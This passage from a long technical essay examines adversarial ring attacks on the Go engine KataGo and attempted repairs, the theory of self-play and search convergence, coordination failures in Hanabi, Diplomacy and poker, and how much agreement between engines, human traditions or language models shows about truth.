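The improved networks resisted the attack only until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against them. The adversary then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. Its score against the old KataGo network fell from 97% to 56%, another sign that each attack suits a particular opponent.

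In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued for another seven months and included further examples from online players. The second was a nine-round arms race. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. The third was a new engine that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The table shows how often the attackers won.

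| Repair | Attack already known | Attack trained against the repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 91% at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Tseng and colleagues found that each of the three repairs coped with a fixed attack but none withstood adaptive attacks. Most of the new attacks used rings again, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside. People hardly notice such differences when they defend, but the networks did not apply what they had learned about one kind of ring to another.

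The two figures for the arms race come from different attackers. The adversary from the final round won 42% of games, while 81% was the win rate of a new adversary trained against the finished defence but not the intermediate versions. The new adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. The rounds also took a lot of computation, mostly to find the attacks, which required 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

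The 91% in the first row came from an attack that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the opponent uses the extra move to rescue a group that should have died. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule prohibits, but the rule seldom affects a game, so ordinary self-play offers little practice with it.

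Search protects KataGo better against this trick than against ring attacks. In *Positional adversarial training*, the team's collection of these games, Pelrine used the trick to beat KataGo at one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. With one of the later ring attacks, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to the training data. Another adversary then learned to build a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, which used 65,536 visits per move.

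*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The ring adversary's average success rate was 23.91% against ResTNet, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network. The version published in 2025 also reports that the average squared error in recognising circular patterns fell from 2.58 to 1.07. The improvement is large, but the tests used an existing adversary, and the earlier repairs also did well until someone trained a new one.

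By mid-November 2026, the top-rated network in KataGo's main run was one of its new transformers. The announcements on KataGo's training site describe these networks as stronger and more efficient but mention no tests on rings, and ratings from games between KataGo networks can't replace such tests. It is not known whether the current networks still misjudge rings, but the results with the experimental transformer give reason to expect that they do.

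### Architecture, experience or algorithm

In a comment on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer offered an explanation based on the architecture. A convolutional network passes information from each point to its neighbours, so it may count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones. A stone with one liberty of its own that receives a count of three from the east would pass a count of four to the west. This works in a group with ends, however many branches it has. In a ring, the total returns to where it started, and the network adds the same liberties again because it does not detect that they have already been counted, so after three times around the ring it would count four liberties as twelve.

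Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They took positions with a closed ring and broke it by changing one or two stones, without affecting the groups' safety, the liberties or the best move. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Such a small change should have made little difference if the positions were just too complicated for KataGo. Inside the network, the clearest differences were in a few components of the 26th layer, and the same components had changed in a network trained on ring positions.

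The double-counting theory fits these results, but convolution can't be the whole cause. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained passes information directly between distant points, and it learned only from its own games. It reached about the level of top professionals, yet it misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board. The original adversary, trained against convolutional KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games without further training. The transformer had only 16 layers, so a much deeper one might still learn to judge rings correctly. ResTNet's results also suggest that architecture affects how often the error occurs.

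Lack of experience is the simplest explanation for KataGo's weakness against large rings, but it seems incomplete. Large rings are rare in normal games, and just 0.08% of the training games were enough to stop the original attack quickly. If KataGo only needed practice, however, nine rounds of games against ring-building opponents should have taught it to deal with rings in general. It learned to handle only the examples, which points to a problem with what the network generalises from them.

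Self-play can also preserve the error, as with the flying dagger. Suppose a ring will die unless its owner defends it, but the owner rates it as safe and plays elsewhere. The opponent uses the same network, so it makes the same mistake and doesn't attack. The ring survives to the end of the game, and the recorded result confirms the mistaken evaluation. An opponent with different habits would break this pattern, so Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of players or using methods designed to approach an unexploitable strategy. Other researchers have used such methods for the video game StarCraft and the board game Stratego.

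These tests have varied the architecture and the training data but not the basic algorithm. Every engine known to have the weakness combines deep learning with self-play, as far as outsiders can tell about the two closed Chinese programs. The experiments therefore don't show whether self-play causes the weakness or whether neural networks of any kind would have trouble with rings. A strong engine trained in another way would help to settle this, and would also provide a more independent check than another engine of the same type.

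### Ladders and other long sequences

According to Wang and colleagues, many Go engines also misread ladders, even with thousands of simulations per move. Each player in a ladder has only one sensible move at a time, but the sequence can last for dozens of moves before it reaches the stone that decides it. A person can trace the diagonal to that stone, while a search has to follow the sequence move by move and may stop too soon. Wang and colleagues also list the flying dagger, which KataGo learned from outside positions, while other engines still play some of its variations badly.

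KataGo's built-in ladder features mostly prevent mistakes with simple ladders, but it still misreads some ladders. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021) shows a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero in which KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time recommended a losing move after more than 500,000 simulations, because it relied on a ladder that doesn't work. The final network of KataGo's 2020 run, from which the public run had continued, read the same ladder correctly.

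KataGo's developer replied that the network had missed a tactic that breaks the ladder, and called this a misreading rather than a true blind spot. The example shows that an engine can get stronger overall and still misjudge a position that an earlier version judged correctly, though a single position can't show that later networks read ladders worse in general. It also complicates the idea of independence, because two networks that shared much of their training disagreed, and the older one was right.

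Architecture seems to matter for ladders as well. ResTNet recognised 80.01% of ladder patterns, compared with 59.15% for the convolutional network. This is consistent with convolutional networks having difficulty carrying information across the board, since each layer combines only nearby points.

Wang and colleagues built another position that is easy for people but hard for engines. Black has several separate groups and can win by connecting two of them whenever White plays between them. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. A small error rate is enough to cause this, because one mistake ruins the plan. If Black had to find 20 correct replies in a row, it would lose about as often with an accuracy of 97.5% per move.

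### The hardest Go problem

Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron* exposed a shared weakness in 2019, before anyone found the ring attack. Its solution involves a rare formation called hanezeki and races between huge groups, in which a difference of one liberty decides the outcome. Some early choices matter only a hundred moves later. According to Jane Street, the engines that failed on it included the version of KataGo released that June. Thomas Redecker, who helped write a detailed modern analysis of the problem, had already publicised how uniformly they failed.

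If the engines had all agreed on a move in this position, their agreement would not have been evidence that the move was right. They had learned from ordinary games, which contain few such shapes and seldom require such exact counting. Jane Street suspected that the engines failed because they had explored too little and their knowledge didn't carry over to unfamiliar positions, which would also explain engines' known trouble with unusual shapes and fights that span the board.

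In the week of special training that followed, KataGo kept its algorithm and started from its existing network, and only the mix of starting positions changed substantially. It succeeded after this training, so the earlier failure was due largely to missing experience rather than to a limit of convolutional networks.

The training also adjusted komi in each game to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that a one-point mistake could turn a win into a loss. Otherwise, one side might have won by a wide margin whatever it played, and the network would have learned nothing about single points from the results.

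The success is narrow. KataGo trained on one problem and its variations, and no adversary searched for similar positions that it would still get wrong. Even within the problem, some of its evaluations remained far from the results of deeper analysis, and in some lines it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seem to be the right moves.

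## What search and game results contribute

While KataGo trained on Problem 120, only its own search and the results of its games corrected its mistakes. Under ideal conditions, these two corrections would lead a learner to the game-theoretic value of every position. Real engines only partly meet those conditions, and some games have no single right way to play.

### How results travel backwards

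A learner can approach the true values of positions by a gradual form of backward induction. When a search reaches a finished game, it returns an exact value, which the learner can store and use when searching from earlier positions.

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A learner keeps a table with one estimate for each heap size, from the viewpoint of the player to move. The estimate for an empty heap starts at −1, because the player facing it has lost, and all the others start at 0. In each round, the learner looks one move ahead from every heap and stores the best result.

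| Counters left | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

After four rounds, every estimate is correct. A learner that looked two moves ahead would need only two rounds, because each search would carry the results twice as far back.

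AlphaGo Zero trains its value output on who won each game, not on the values its search finds. Silver and colleagues describe its training as approximate policy iteration, a method that alternates between improving a policy, or way of playing, and evaluating it. Search improves the policy because it usually picks much stronger moves than the policy alone. The game results then show how well this stronger player does from each position.

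The same backward argument applies. Suppose the program already plays perfectly when at most ten moves remain. Games from those positions then end with the right result, so training can give the positions their exact values. The program can then use these values to play perfectly when eleven moves remain by looking one move ahead, and so on back to the first move.

Neither search nor game results would be enough alone. Without results, search can only make the engine's estimates agree with each other. Results only measure how the current player does against itself unless the engine also has search or some other way to compare moves.

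### Proofs and their conditions

Backward induction is exact, but it has to label every position. Tree search examines far fewer positions, so the accuracy of its answer needs a separate proof. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári argued that the estimates of a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search approach the true values as the number of simulations grows.

Shah, Xie and Xu found in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) that this proof was incomplete. It assumed that averages in the tree converge as quickly as averages of independent samples, but the simulations are not independent, because earlier ones influence which moves later ones try. They repaired the argument by using a larger exploration bonus. For a position with N visits and a move from it with n visits, their bonus grows like N^(1/4)/n^(1/2), where the original used √(log N/n). AlphaGo Zero's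 bonus is proportional to N^(1/2)/n, which is similar in form but not covered by their proof.

The proof also concerns a single decision-maker, not two opponents, and assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. Cömer and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 to problems involving chance, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

A rough calculation with AlphaGo Zero's search formula shows why more simulations help. Suppose c_puct is 1, move A has a policy probability of 0.7, and move B has a probability of 0.3 and a value 0.1 lower than A's. About 6% of the simulations go to B in a search of 1,600, but only 0.7% do in a search of 160,000. The average value over all simulations is therefore 0.006 below A's value in the shorter search and 0.0007 below it in the longer one.

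This calculation assumes that the values reaching the search are right. Before the search reaches finished games, they come from the network. For a tree of fixed depth, Shah, Xie and Xu prove a bound of the form

error ≤ δ·ε₀ + O(1/√n)

where n is now the total number of simulations, ε₀ is the largest error in the values at the ends of the tree, and δ is a constant below 1 that depends on the depth. The second term shrinks with more simulations and the first does not. If ε₀ is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, no number of simulations can push the guaranteed error below 0.1. Only a deeper tree or better values can do that, and providing better values is the job of training.

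Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, worked out when the whole cycle of search and training converges for two opponents. They require three things:

- The search reduces the error by a fixed factor in the positions it examines.
- The learned function carries this improvement over to all other positions without enlarging the errors too much.
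- The program visits a set of positions that represents the whole game.

Under these conditions, the expected error after L rounds is at most a constant times ρ^L, for some ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds would reduce the error about a thousandfold.

The team proved that a program can meet the conditions if it visits positions at random and estimates each new position from the most similar ones it has stored. If a position is described by d continuous numbers, the number of samples required for an error of ε grows roughly like ε^−(d+4). With only ten such numbers, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much data. No method can do much better in the worst case, because the exponent is always at least d + 2. AlphaGo Zero's success with far more complicated positions therefore can't come from a guarantee that holds for every game, and its network must be exploiting regularities in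 Go.

No such proof covers a neural network that sees a tiny fraction of the positions in chess or Go. The known failures involve the conditions that are hardest to meet. KataGo has trouble with new kinds of rings because an improvement in some positions does not carry over to others, and the large errors in rarely visited positions come from visiting too few of them. Stable training is not guaranteed either. Plaat attributes AlphaGo Zero's stability partly to small training steps, which made divergence unlikely but required a great many games.

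### Small games with known answers

In Hex, the self-play cycle can reach perfect results from the starting position. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and tested the best against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on these boards. On every size, the best networks were about as strong as MoHex. Training one to nearly this level on the largest board took a little under three hours on a single graphics card.

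The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, so at that rate an 11 by 11 board would need about 49 times as much as a 9 by 9 board. More training could also make up for less search, and vice versa. Ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much search during play, as one would expect if training stores what searches have found.

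The games began from an empty board, so they don't show that the networks would play perfectly from every position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) checked individual moves in Connect Four against an exact solver. Their AlphaZero program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, but all 60 of its games contained a mismatch, and the first usually came within the first two moves. The solver prefers faster wins, so some mismatched moves may have been just as good under the rules. But in the game the paper charts, the exact value swung between won, drawn and lost, which only real mistakes can cause.

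Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training targets and left the search unchanged. In Connect Four, this raised the match rate to 84.9%, but the program still didn't play a perfect game. The effect was much larger in Chomp, where players take turns removing a square of a grid along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top left square loses. On a 10 by 11 grid, the ordinary program matched the solver on 47.4% of moves, while the program trained with the extra targets played all 60 games perfectly. The network could evidently represent the right moves in those games, so it had been limited by the information that search and results supplied. In positions reached by random moves, the improved program matched the solver 83% of the time.

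### Strength with and without search

AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it, when it played whichever move its network gave the highest probability. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, although a gap that large can't be measured directly. The network alone was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which was rated 3,144 with search on many machines.

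The network behind the lower figure had trained on the search's choices, so that figure still reflects the effect of search. AlphaGo Zero's win over the network of the same design trained to predict human moves is a fairer test of the training data. Both players could use search during the games, so the difference came from what they had learned.

Some of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its network design rather than from search or game results. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's design with a newer type of convolutional network added more than 600 Elo, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

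Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the uses of search more clearly. They studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game instead of the given rules. In eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and 9 by 9 Go, they switched off the search at different stages. In the table, 0% is an untrained program and 100% is the full MuZero.

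| Where the program uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choice of moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and play after training | 100% |

Search thus helped mostly during training, by improving both the targets and the situations from which the program learned. Go was an exception in that search during play also helped a great deal. Training didn't require deep search, however. Even in Go, looking only two moves ahead during training produced a reasonably strong policy.

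More search could also make play worse. In the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues had the program try every available action and choose the one with the highest estimated value. Even with an exact simulator, it did far worse than when it followed its policy without search. They suspect that the value estimates are least reliable for actions the policy rarely chooses. A search guided by the policy mostly avoids those actions, so it avoids such errors more than it corrects them.

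### Learning Go without search

Full-sized Go can be learned to a good amateur level with no tree search at all. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program called QZero from random play for five months on seven graphics cards. Its single network estimates the value Q(s,a) of every move a in position s, and the program chooses moves with high estimates more often. Leaving out a term that rewards varied play, training pulls each estimate towards

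r − Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

where r is the reward if the game has just ended and 0 otherwise, s′ is the position after the move, and π(a′|s′) is the probability of each reply a′. Each update thus carries information back by one move, much like a round in the counters table. Results can therefore travel backwards without a search, though in small steps and only along the games that the program has played.

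The start of training depends heavily on game results. In three attempts, Liu and Wang started with this rule, and the network soon gave every move the same value and never recovered. Its training error was still low because identical values satisfy the rule nearly everywhere except at the end of a game. They then trained the network on final results first, and all three further attempts succeeded.

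On an online Go server, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan, which Liu and Wang estimate as 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. Their claim that this is comparable to AlphaGo refers to AlphaGo's network without search, which was rated about 2,200. Top professionals are rated 3,600 to 3,800. QZero also played without search, so the closest comparison is with AlphaGo Zero's network alone, which was about 1,000 points stronger. That gap does not isolate the effect of search during training, because AlphaGo Zero also had a larger network and far more computing power, and QZero was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it.

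### Why two-player games have one answer

In two-player zero-sum games, separate training runs have the same target value, because every Nash equilibrium gives White the same average result. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose run A finds an equilibrium in which White's average result is a, and run B finds one in which it is b. White's strategy from run A secures at least a against any opponent, because Black's strategy from that run is a best reply to it. For the same reason, Black's strategy from run B holds White to at most b. When these two strategies play each other, White's average result is at least a and at most b, so a ≤ b. Swapping the runs gives b ≤ a, so a = b.

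This argument requires a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. By the same argument, equilibrium strategies from different runs can be played against each other without either side getting a worse result, even if the strategies usually open differently.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Partners in a cooperative game have no such guarantee. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they both receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and the program always scores 1 with its training partner. But two separately trained programs agree only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. More training would not help, because each program's results in training are already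 perfect.

The card game Hanabi has the same problem on a larger scale. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints so that together they can play cards in the right order. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that learns that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card", though "red" would have worked just as well.

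Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. They compared how each program scored, out of a maximum of 25, when it played with its training partners and when it played with the other eleven programs trained by the same method.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
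| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play randomly relabels the colours for each partner during training, so a convention that depends on a particular colour no longer works. Scores with training partners hardly changed, so those scores alone could not have shown which programs would play well with other partners.

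Twenty people from a board game club then played one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their random seeds. Agreement between runs of the same design was therefore weak evidence that people would understand its hints.

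### Diplomacy with two and seven players

The board game Diplomacy allows a more direct comparison, because it can be played by two or seven players under nearly the same rules. Players simultaneously move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without human games. At each turn, DORA looks one step ahead for an approximate equilibrium among promising moves and trains its networks on the result.

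DORA was superhuman in the two-player variant, averaging 87% of the available points in 26 games against top players of that variant, or 78% after correcting for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues also proved that an exact version of the method, with a table in place of the networks, converges in two-player zero-sum games if it visits every position infinitely often. Even so, a program trained specifically to exploit the real program won 90.5% of their games, much like the attacks on KataGo.

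With seven players, the outcome depended on who the other six were. A player as strong as the other six would score one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The last two rows of the table compare two runs of DORA with different seeds.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
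| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

The last two rows suggest that the two runs had settled on different equilibria, because each did badly when playing with the other. If they had differed only in strength, the stronger run should have scored above 14.3%. An attack in Diplomacy often needs support from another player, who has to name exactly the same move, so players who expect different moves fail to help each other.

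Human games helped to select an equilibrium that fits human play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program with a similar method but started it from human games. It scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. Human data was useful even if human players were not objectively right, because the best move depends partly on what the other players expect.

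### Poker

Poker lies between these cases. The two-player game is zero-sum and has a unique value, but hidden cards make that value harder to reach. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play can cycle between strategies in games with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its previous choice goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, although the right strategy is to play each a third of the time.

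Regret matching tracks how much better each action would have done than the learner's actual play. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to these regrets, ignoring negative ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its strategies over time approaches an equilibrium, even if the current strategy keeps changing.

The guarantee does not hold with six players. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, a program that learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em by playing against copies of itself and still beat leading professionals. Professionals have a rule of thumb against "limping", which means entering a hand by only matching the minimum bet. The exception is the small blind, the seat that has already paid half that bet. Pluribus confirmed this rule, as it tried limping early in training and gradually stopped.

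Pluribus contradicted another rule, that a player who ended one betting round by calling should not open the next with a bet. Professionals call such a bet a donk bet and consider it a mistake, but Pluribus made donk bets much more often than the professionals did.

Both preferences came from self-play, and the program's winning record is some evidence in their favor. But the record covers its play as a whole, so it can't show that the donk bets in particular were good. In a six-player game, their merit may also depend on how the other five play. Poker gives players far less opportunity to cooperate than Diplomacy does, which probably explains why a self-taught strategy did well among humans.

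## Does rediscovery show convergence on truth?

Every position in chess and Go has a single true value, which six-player poker lacks. An engine and a human tradition that agree about an opening may therefore both have come closer to the truth about it. The argument that they have rests on four premises:

1. Engines and people learned the games independently.
2. They agree more often than chance or a shared bias would explain.
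3. The best explanation for the agreement is that both track the true values of positions.
4. The same holds for other learners that search and real outcomes correct.

If the first three are true, the human openings that engines rediscovered are probably sound. The fourth would extend the conclusion beyond games, for instance to language models.

### Imitation in human openings

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained without human games, so most doubts about independence concern whether human players chose their moves independently of one another. If ten thousand players open with 1.e4 because their teachers did, their games reflect far fewer than ten thousand separate judgements.

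Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, looked for such copying in 3.45 million games between strong players from 1971 to 2019. They started from a model in which players copy the previous year's games at random, so that each move keeps its share on average. Then they gave every move i a growth factor f_i, which makes its expected share in the next year

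f_i·x_i / Σ_j f_j·x_j

where x_i is the number of games with that move this year. If players chose one move 60 times and another 40 times, equal factors leave the second move at 40%. A factor of 1.2 for the second move and 1 for the first would raise it to 48/108, or 44%. The factors could depend on a move's popularity, on its results, and on what the year's 50 highest-rated players did with it.

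Lappo and colleagues found a different pattern in each of the three positions they studied. After 1.d4, the main replies 1...d5 and 1...Nf6 both tended to gain players when they were less common, the opposite of following the crowd. In the Caro-Kann (1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5), players moved away from 3.exd5 because it was scoring badly, and engines also prefer 3.e5. In the Najdorf Sicilian, 6.h3 spread after the top 50 players had done well with it, which the researchers interpret as imitation of prestigious players.

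The Caro-Kann result is an example of outcome feedback working slowly among human players. The Najdorf result is harder to interpret, because strong engines introduced pawn moves of this kind. Leading players and their followers may have learned 6.h3 from the same programs instead of from each other, and yearly totals can't show which happened. Either way, recent chess theory is not independent of engines. But the Sicilian and the Ruy Lopez are much older than any strong engine, and Go professionals had worked out their joseki before any program could beat them.

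Go players also copy one another. Beheim cites earlier research in which players favoured popular moves even after the analysis adjusted for the moves' results and the players' own past choices. In seventeenth-century China, the rules fixed the positions of the first four stones, so the uniformity of those openings does not reflect players' judgement. Komi, the compensation for moving second, became standard only in the early 1950s. Before then, White had to play more aggressively to catch up, and Black could play safe. AlphaGo Zero trained with a komi of 7.5 points, so if it rejects an opening from 1800, the old masters may still have been right to play it under their own rules.

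Copying among people does not explain why they agree with an engine that copied none of them. Suppose a whole tradition follows one master who picked an opening out of ten by drawing lots. An engine choosing independently would match the tradition only one time in ten. Imitation reduces the number of independent human judgements behind an opening, perhaps to a handful, but it doesn't make those judgements more likely to match the engine's. The first premise therefore holds if it refers to a few traditions and not to thousands of players.

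### The right baseline for chance

Go has 16,902 possible combinations for the first two moves, allowing for symmetry, but 49 of them account for 99% of the games Beheim examined. A program that picked a combination at random would choose one of those 49 about 0.3% of the time, so chance can't explain why engines open as people do.

Random play is a very weak baseline, though. An empty Go board has 55 different first moves after allowing for symmetry, so two players choosing evenly among them would agree in one game out of 55. If both players know only that the corners come first and that opening stones belong on the third or fourth line, they have three moves to choose from (3-3, 3-4 and 4-4) and would agree a third of the time. Such simple knowledge could therefore account for much of the agreement.

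That idea is itself a discovery about the game, since the edges do help to enclose territory. Agreement between engines and people is good evidence for such general ideas, but much weaker evidence for the choices that remain within them. Beheim notes that AlphaZero settled on 1.d4, 1.e4, 1.Nf3 and 1.c4 in roughly the human proportions. The list of moves is more informative than the proportions, because chance can decide which of several equal moves a training run prefers, as happened when the four runs split evenly over the Ruy Lopez.

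Engines and people would also agree if they shared a bias. Go engines misjudge ring-shaped groups, a mistake people don't make. But there may be other biases that both share and nobody has noticed, because comparing human and engine play would not reveal them.

### Truth or ease of learning

People and engines could also agree because both find what is easy to learn. Both improve by playing imperfect opponents, so both favour openings in which rough principles are enough. Suppose two first moves keep the draw, but one requires fifteen precise moves in a row while the other allows small errors. Nearly every learner will prefer the easier move, and their agreement is no evidence of the other move's true value. They would agree on the easier move even if it lost to a refutation that hardly anyone could find.

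Game results limit how much ease of learning can explain, because a weak move that is easy to learn stops working once opponents learn to answer it. AlphaZero and human masters both gave up the Centre Game, for example. Ease of learning therefore better explains a lasting preference for one sound move over another than a lasting preference for a bad move.

The history of Go also counts against the idea that engines and humans share openings only because those openings are easy to find, since players should find easy ideas early. Beheim argues that the professionals of 2016 had no need to see AlphaGo's style as a radical break. Players a century earlier would have seen it as one, and those of the feudal era would have found it utterly foreign. So professionals had been moving towards the engines' openings for centuries before the engines existed. The introduction of komi explains some of this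 movement, but probably not all of it.

McGrath and colleagues asked whether chess knowledge develops in a natural order or by chance, and found some of both. AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first moves while people widened theirs, yet the two ended up with similar preferences. This similarity is easier to explain if the preferred moves are better, at least in play between strong but imperfect opponents.

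A direct test would compare the mistakes people and engines make in positions with known values. If both converge on the truth, they should agree far more often on right moves than on equally natural-looking wrong ones. The tablebase studies counted only the engines' mistakes, so this comparison is still missing. For now, the evidence supports a modest form of the third premise. An opening that both people and engines have kept after long testing is probably sound, but their shared preference for it over another sound opening may have little to do with its true value.

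### How often an agreed move is wrong

How much an agreement is worth depends on how often two players make the same mistake. Suppose two engines each find the right move in 90% of positions, and every position has one right move and four plausible wrong ones. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong moves, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of positions. Both are wrong in 1%, and in a quarter of those they pick the same wrong move. The share of agreed moves that are wrong is

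0.0025 / (0.81 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.3%

Now suppose the engines make the same error in 5% of positions. Each still errs in 10% of positions overall, so its independent error rate in the other 95% is 5/95, or 5.3%. Both are right in 0.95 × 0.947² ≈ 85.3% of all positions, and they choose the same wrong move by chance in less than 0.1%. An agreed move is wrong about 5.6% of the time, eighteen times as often as before.

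The first calculation assumes that each position has one best move, that all mistakes are equally likely, and that all positions are equally difficult. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions fails while each engine stays at 90%.

| Assumption | Positions where the engines agree | Agreed moves that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, one right move, four equally tempting wrong ones | 81% | 0.3% |
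| Two right moves and three wrong ones | 41% | 0.8% |
| One wrong move attracts every error | 82% | 1.2% |
| A fifth of positions are hard (50% accuracy), the rest are certain | 86% | 1.4% |
| The same error in 5% of positions | 90% | 5.6% |

When positions have two right moves, the engines disagree in 59% of them, and in about two thirds of those disagreements neither has made a mistake. When some positions are hard and others easy, an agreed move is wrong 1.4% of the time on average, but 20% of the time in hard positions. This can happen without a common bias, as long as the engines find the same positions difficult.

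The engines agree most often in the last row, but there their agreement is the weakest evidence that their moves are right. Someone who saw only the moves would mistake the higher rate of agreement for stronger evidence. The true value of the 5% figure is unknown for chess and Go openings because nobody knows the right moves. Researchers can measure it for language models by using questions with known answers.

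### Checked results and human approval

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it resembles AlphaGo Lee, whose training began with human moves, more than AlphaGo Zero. Two models that make the same claim may both have learned it from the same web page, so their agreement can't be treated as independent evidence that the claim is true. Later training can correct what a model learned from people, but how well it does depends on where the reward comes from.

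One source of reward is a result that a program can check. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program tests each one, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For code, the check can be a set of tests. For mathematics, it can be a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The reward does the same job as z, the game result in AlphaGo Zero's loss. Both checks have gaps, because tests cover only some inputs and a person may have mistranslated the problem into the proof checker's language. People can narrow these gaps by adding tests or correcting the translation.

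The other source is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns a reward r that predicts their choices. In the usual form,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The best fit then gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and asking more raters of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. The process has no equivalent of a game opponent who finds the refutation of a bad move. Raters who can check the facts do reward true answers, and where the aim is a pleasant tone, raters' approval is close to the real goal. The fourth premise therefore fits training on checked results much better than training on approval. It doesn't apply to questions without a unique answer, just as it fails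 in games without a unique value.

There is little experimental evidence on how training a model on checked results differs from training it on approval. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that training such as RLHF can make a model concentrate on one answer without making that answer more accurate. Ding analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, attempted each question 50 times. On 77% of the questions, it gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version was less consistent and about equally accurate. These results fit Ding's explanation but don't establish it, since the two versions may differ in many ways besides their RLHF. The study also doesn't compare otherwise identical models trained in the two ways.

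### Shared errors in language models

How much shared errors weaken agreement between models as evidence depends on how often the models fail on the same questions and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

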